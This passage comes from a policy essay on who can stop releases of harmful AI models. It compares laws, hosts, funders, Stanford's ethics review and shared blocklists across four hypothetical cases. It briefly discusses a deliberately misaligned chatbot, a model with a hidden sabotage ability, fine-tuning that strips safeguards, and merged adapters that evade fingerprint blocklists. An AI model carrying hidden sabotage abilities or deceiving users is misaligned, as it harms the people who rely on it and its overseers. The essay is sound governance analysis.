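AlgorithmWatch supported the EU ban because the DSA mainly addresses how platforms spread sexual deepfakes after somebody has made them. The ban could also reduce over-removal, because if regulators can close the services that produce these images, hosts will have fewer of them to judge in a hurry.

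### Models that no law names

These laws all concern sexual images, so of the four kinds of deliberately harmful model, they directly address only the kind made for sexual abuse. No EU, UK or US federal law specifically forbids publishing a model organism, a model made to imitate hateful speech, or a scientific model tuned towards hazardous biology or chemistry.

General laws still apply to what people do with such models. Many European countries punish incitement to hatred, so someone who posted GPT-4chan's output there could break the law. In the United States, the constitution protects most hateful speech. A model's weights produce no text until someone runs them, so a prosecutor would probably have had an easier case against Kilcher for running his bots than for uploading the model.

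For biology and chemistry models, the obstacle to prosecution is usually intent. US law forbids distributing information about weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans such a use. Someone who publicly posts a toxin model with a note about drug safety is unlikely to meet that test. Export controls, which the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's paper, could conceivably cover such a model, though US export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

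The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including help with biological weapons. A laboratory's specialised DNA model will rarely be both general and large enough to count. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a person who fine-tunes one of the large general-purpose models normally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model for a hazardous task can take a tiny fraction of that computing power.

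The doctoral student's financial chatbot is even further from being prohibited. The AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. That ban might apply to a company that put the chatbot into a banking app, but the student could probably upload the weights lawfully in the EU, the UK and the US if they were published for other researchers with a clear warning. Hugging Face would also be free to refuse them.

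## How the arrangements compare on four test cases

The law leaves most harmful models to the people who make, fund and host them. The cases so far suggest five requirements for a credible screen:

- It acts before copies spread. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan within days, but people kept the copies they already had.
- It covers makers who don't volunteer. Someone who builds a tool for undressing classmates won't submit it to an ethics board.
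- Its reviewers can judge the hazard and don't depend on the maker. A moderator who recognises a fake nude may have no idea whether a protein is dangerous, and a university that wants a grant has a reason to find its own project harmless.
- Someone can enforce the decision. The American advisers who asked *Science* to withhold Fouchier's methods had no power over the journal.
- The maker, and anyone the model harms, can learn the reasons and appeal. Without reasons, outsiders can't tell a safety decision from a political favour.

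Meeting all five at once is hard because reviewers who act early know less about what the model can do, and those who cover every upload have little time for each.

### Four hypothetical models

Suppose four models are ready for release. A hobbyist has fine-tuned an open-weight chatbot on posts from a racist forum and plans to upload it under a pseudonym. A student has trained an adapter on a classmate's photographs so that an image model can generate fake nudes of her, and has put the classmate's name in its title. The doctoral student has finished the chatbot that gives reckless financial advice. A university laboratory with an NIH grant has fine-tuned a DNA model on virus data to help vaccine designers, but the model can also propose more dangerous viruses.

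| Model | Who sees it first | Who could refuse | If it appeared on another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech model | The host's software, then whoever finds the page | The host | The new host would start again, probably after a complaint |
| Undressing adapter | The host's software, then other users, and perhaps the classmate much later | The host, which may have a legal duty once it knows | The classmate would have to find and report it again |
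| Misaligned chatbot | The student's supervisor and colleagues | The supervisor, the university, a funder that set conditions, and the host | The university could discipline the student but couldn't remove a stranger's copy |
| Virus-design model | The funder, which reads the proposal before the model exists | The funder, the university, the head of the laboratory and the host | The funder could penalise the laboratory but couldn't remove a stranger's copy |

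The hobbyist would be breaking the rules almost anywhere. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven hosts, and all seven prohibit or restrict hateful content. But nobody has to look at the model before it goes online, so if the hobbyist describes it as a chatbot with a sense of humour, it may stay up until a user tries it and complains.

The law is most helpful against the adapter, especially in Britain, but it will usually be used only after publication, and copies may stay online for years. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an app that undressed pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub, which quickly disabled copies that users reported. Gorwa and Veale found that several imitations still appeared to be on GitHub in autumn 2023.

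The doctoral student's supervisor can say no, but no procedure prompts the supervisor to consider the question. An American ethics board could do little even if it received the project. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the federal rule that such boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could therefore protect volunteers who talk to the chatbot in an experiment, but not people who download it later. This gap hardly matters for a chatbot that gives obviously bad advice, but it would matter for a model with a hidden ability to carry out sabotage, which could be released from the same university in the same way.

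More people have the power to stop the virus-design model than any of the others, and the first of them sees it at the proposal stage. But the 2026 US policy probably doesn't cover a model trained on data files. NIH could still write a release condition into the grant if somebody there noticed the risk.

The clearest rules apply to the adapter, which nobody can check before it goes online. Several people could stop the virus-design model in advance, but no rule requires them to. Adding that rule would be much easier than arranging a check on the adapter, because a funder could do it by changing the terms of its grants.

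### How far the analogy with biology holds

The United States oversees dangerous pathogens by regulating listed agents, issuing guidance to laboratories and attaching conditions to funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). These controls work because a virologist needs the pathogen, a secure laboratory, a job and usually a grant, and whoever supplies each one can ask what she is doing.

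An anonymous uploader needs only a free base model, some computing time and an email address. There is no laboratory to inspect and no grant to withdraw. Someone who steals a virus sample has to keep it alive and grow more of it, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly in minutes. Biological review already has little power over private laboratories that receive no federal money, and the uploader doesn't even need laboratory equipment.

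People who favour screening can fairly reply that AI has other points of control, though each covers only part of the problem. Much of the riskiest scientific work takes place in funded laboratories, training a leading general model requires a data centre, and most people get their models from a few large hosts.

Control over large computers affects base models. It could be useful for hazardous biology, where filtering the training data seems to work fairly well. It does nothing about the adapter, which someone can train on a home computer.

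The large hosts cover far more. About 44,000 models accounted for nearly all downloads from Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a lot to review but a small fraction of the models on the site. But a host learns which models are popular only after people have copied them. Popularity is also a poor guide to harm when the target is a private person, because one malicious classmate with the adapter can do the harm.

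Hosts also don't always want to use this control. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, a private storage feature it advertised as a way to keep access to a model even after it was deleted from the site. If a host refuses to moderate at all, Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to put pressure on the companies it relies on, such as app stores, payment services and the firms that keep websites online. That might force the worst hosts onto hidden networks, where fewer people would find them.

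The analogy with biology is most useful for the virus-design model, because its makers depend on grants and employers, and anyone who wants to build one of its designs still needs a laboratory and materials. The analogy is fairly useful for the doctoral student, who also has an employer, and of little use for the hobbyist or the adapter.

### A review board for access to models

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a review board for foundation models, the large general models that other people adapt. They published the proposal in May, less than three weeks before Kilcher's video. Two of them, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, later wrote the June statement condemning his bots.

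Under the proposal, a developer would announce which models it was willing to share. A researcher who wanted access would write two or three pages on the study's purpose, the kind of access it required and how to manage the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would read the request and could question the researcher. The board would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. The developer could ignore the recommendation, but others would be able to see that it had.

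Liang and colleagues wanted each decision to be about a particular researcher, model and purpose, because specific cases are easier to reason about than a general policy. They expected shared norms to emerge from a series of such decisions, much as they do from court cases.

This board would never have considered GPT-4chan, because it would review requests for access and Kilcher didn't need to make one. His base model was already public. The proposal covers only developers who volunteer, and their control of the weights is the only means of enforcement. Liang and colleagues think the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any might become unrealistic and achieve little.

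A small version of the board could still help the doctoral student. Other researchers would apply to it for the chatbot's weights, and experienced reviewers would vet the applicants, which Hugging Face now leaves to whoever uploaded the model. The virus laboratory could use the same arrangement if some of the reviewers understood biosecurity. The student and the laboratory would each have to want it, and the reviewers would have to start work before anyone uploaded the weights publicly.

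### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tested a review that starts earlier. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), established in 2020, covers researchers who apply to some of the university's grant programmes. They must explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. Academics from fields including computer science, medicine and philosophy comment on the plan, and the grant programme holds back the money until the review is complete. Bernstein and colleagues chose the funding stage because AI researchers often seek funding but rarely need anything from a university ethics board.

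In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised issues that the researchers had missed. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their research. All of them were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to.

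These results suggest that researchers will tolerate such a review, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents harm. Bernstein and colleagues evaluated their own programme using participants' reports, and they acknowledge that they don't know how participants thought about ethics beforehand. A few participants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific part of their project that they had changed, and six others said it was too early to tell but expected some influence. Nobody measured whether the review led a team to restrict or withhold a model.

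One case shows how gently the panel handled misuse. A team planned remote-sensing models for environmental work and admitted that authoritarian governments could use them for surveillance. It argued that these governments could already afford to build their own, so the added risk was small. The panellists pointed out that this assumed the governments would prefer other data and models. They suggested that the team study how people in each area were already being watched, but did not ask for a reply.

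By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for research worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The submission also reported a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. One team wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, from an example in the ESR's instructions, that people could use the tool to find poisons. The team promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

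That is the closest real example to the virus-design model. The review succeeded in getting people to discuss the danger before the tool existed, but deciding what to do about it was harder than spotting it. A panel would need specialists for such cases, and Stanford HAI says that adding reviews takes time and expertise.

The ESR is more independent than a laboratory reviewing itself, though the panellists work for the same university as the applicants. Their first comments are anonymous so that criticism doesn't sour relations with colleagues. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the programme makes the final decision. Researchers can argue their case with the panel's chairs, which is useful though not a formal appeal. The hobbyist and the classmate would never go through this review because they don't want a grant.

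### Opening models in proportion to their safety

Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model only as openly as they can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, approved researchers could download the weights, and others could work with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they have no access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

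Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues think formal international standards would be better in principle but take too long. They want the institutes to learn from the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which has a scientific board to assess new developments in chemistry.

This arrangement would provide more expertise and independence than a host or a university usually has. It would also reduce the inconsistency in which one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people create biological or other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek had already published the weights of R1, which scored higher on a set of general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that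 these benchmarks don't measure that risk, so the comparison suggests a lack of common standards but doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous.

The safety of open weights is hard to demonstrate. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can only hope to make this burdensome. Passing a test as released would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. The institutes would also have to try to remove its safeguards, using as much skill and computing power as they expect a misuser to have, and then test it again.

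The proposal also concerns the most advanced general models. The hobbyist's chatbot would probably fall below a capability threshold, and so, certainly, would the adapter, which is technically trivial and dangerous mainly to one person. The virus-design model is more likely to be caught, provided that the institutes extend their tests to specialised models. But participation would be voluntary unless governments changed the law, so a developer who expected to fail could decline to take part.

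### More evidence and staff for hosts

Only hosts are likely to encounter makers who avoid every institution. Gorwa and Veale don't think a host can or should analyse every model for every harm on its own, so they recommend that outsiders do part of the work. A host could publish templates, or "evidence packs", listing what someone reporting a model should provide. A report on the adapter might include a link, sample images and proof of whom they depict, while a report on the virus-design model would have to include a specialist's test results.

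Gorwa and Veale also want hosts to look for harmful models before anyone complains. Software could scan descriptions for keywords and flag models for review, and staff could look for the ones it missed. The proposal includes properly funded appeals and a way for uploaders to answer complaints.

The templates would help the classmate immediately, because she would know what to send and a moderator could act without working out what the adapter does. They would help less in the biology case. Gorwa and Veale doubt that EU law would oblige a host to act on evidence that takes scientific analysis to verify. A host could receive a well-founded warning about the virus-design model and have no legal duty to respond, especially since publishing the model may be lawful.

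As proposed, most of this happens after publication. A host could act earlier by holding suspicious uploads until someone had checked them. If Hugging Face's software flagged 2% of each day's new models, staff would have about 50 to check, and an honest researcher might wait a day or two. The adapter with the classmate's name in the title would probably be among the 50. The same adapter under a meaningless name would get through, so the host would still need complaints and its own searches.

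This is the most practical of the proposals for the hobbyist's model and the adapter. Its main weakness is limited independence, since the host would pay the reviewers and write the rules, and hosts have commercial reasons to keep popular models online.

### Shared blocklists

If hosts also shared fingerprints of the models they removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend, the classmate might not have to report the same file on every site. Hosts could check each upload against the shared fingerprints before anyone downloads the new copy, and the check would work even if the uploader did not cooperate.

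However, a simple fingerprint would miss altered files. Wang and colleagues found 63 models whose makers said they had merged adapters into full models, and a merged adapter would no longer match its original fingerprint. A blocklist would therefore catch people who copy files in bulk more often than people who alter them.

Another limit is that hosts agree on rules for only some kinds of model. All seven hosts that Wang and colleagues compared restrict hateful content and models that imitate real people, although the details differ. There is no common rule for misaligned research models or virus-design models, so the other hosts would learn very little from one host's removal of such a model.

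A shared list would also spread mistakes and political decisions. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face cited the licence of the underlying voice software when it removed models that made Xi Jinping sing, but they consider the removal politically motivated. If other hosts had automatically copied it, the satire might have disappeared from all of them, recorded as a licence violation. Each entry should therefore state the specific reason for removal, and each host should decide for itself whether that reason applies. When an uploader wins an appeal, the correction should go to every host that uses the list.

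Some uploaders already try to exploit strict moderation. Wang and colleagues found four developers who put politically sensitive Chinese phrases in their model descriptions to discourage theft, apparently hoping that stricter hosts would remove unauthorised copies. People would surely also try to get rivals' models onto a shared blocklist.

### The case against central review

Some of these problems would be worse if one body had to approve every release. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, and they would probably supply many of the experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists a less concentrated market among the benefits that people expect from open models. A costly approval process could reduce that benefit by protecting dominant companies. A government could also use the body to suppress models it disliked for political reasons, and uploaders would have no other host.

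Making oversight independent of the funder also takes political effort. Many biosafety advocates want biological research overseen from outside the department that funds it, but Reason points out that this would require an act of Congress.

Central review can also be slow, even when everyone agrees that it is necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that American universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy on pathogen research when President Trump ordered its replacement. The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but it took more than a year. An AI model held for review that long might be obsolete before anyone could study it.

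Much of the burden would fall on outsiders. A board could ask for a university affiliation because this is easy to check, but many independent researchers do not have one. Supporters of open release prefer to rely on the community. One speaker at an event described by Stanford HAI thought that open-source developers had often done a good job of "public enforcement" against risky practices. This happened with GPT-4chan, when users and academics objected in public and the host changed its mind. But they could object only because Kilcher had announced the model, and people had already downloaded it by then. There would be no similar public debate about an adapter that a few classmates shared among themselves.

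There is little evidence that reviewing AI research makes anyone safer. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) called for more research on the effects of ethics review and more experiments with ways to conduct it. The Stanford results don't settle the question, and neither do the conference figures, which are mostly counts of flags and rejections.

These objections are convincing against a single board for all models. Such a board would spend most of its time on harmless uploads, while the people most determined to cause harm went elsewhere. The objections are weaker against a narrow review of models like the virus-design one, where there are few projects to examine, the makers already apply for grants, and a mistake could be very serious. The lack of evidence is also a reason to start small and measure the results. A funder could send a random half of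 its borderline proposals to an outside panel, then compare what the projects in each half published and who could download it.
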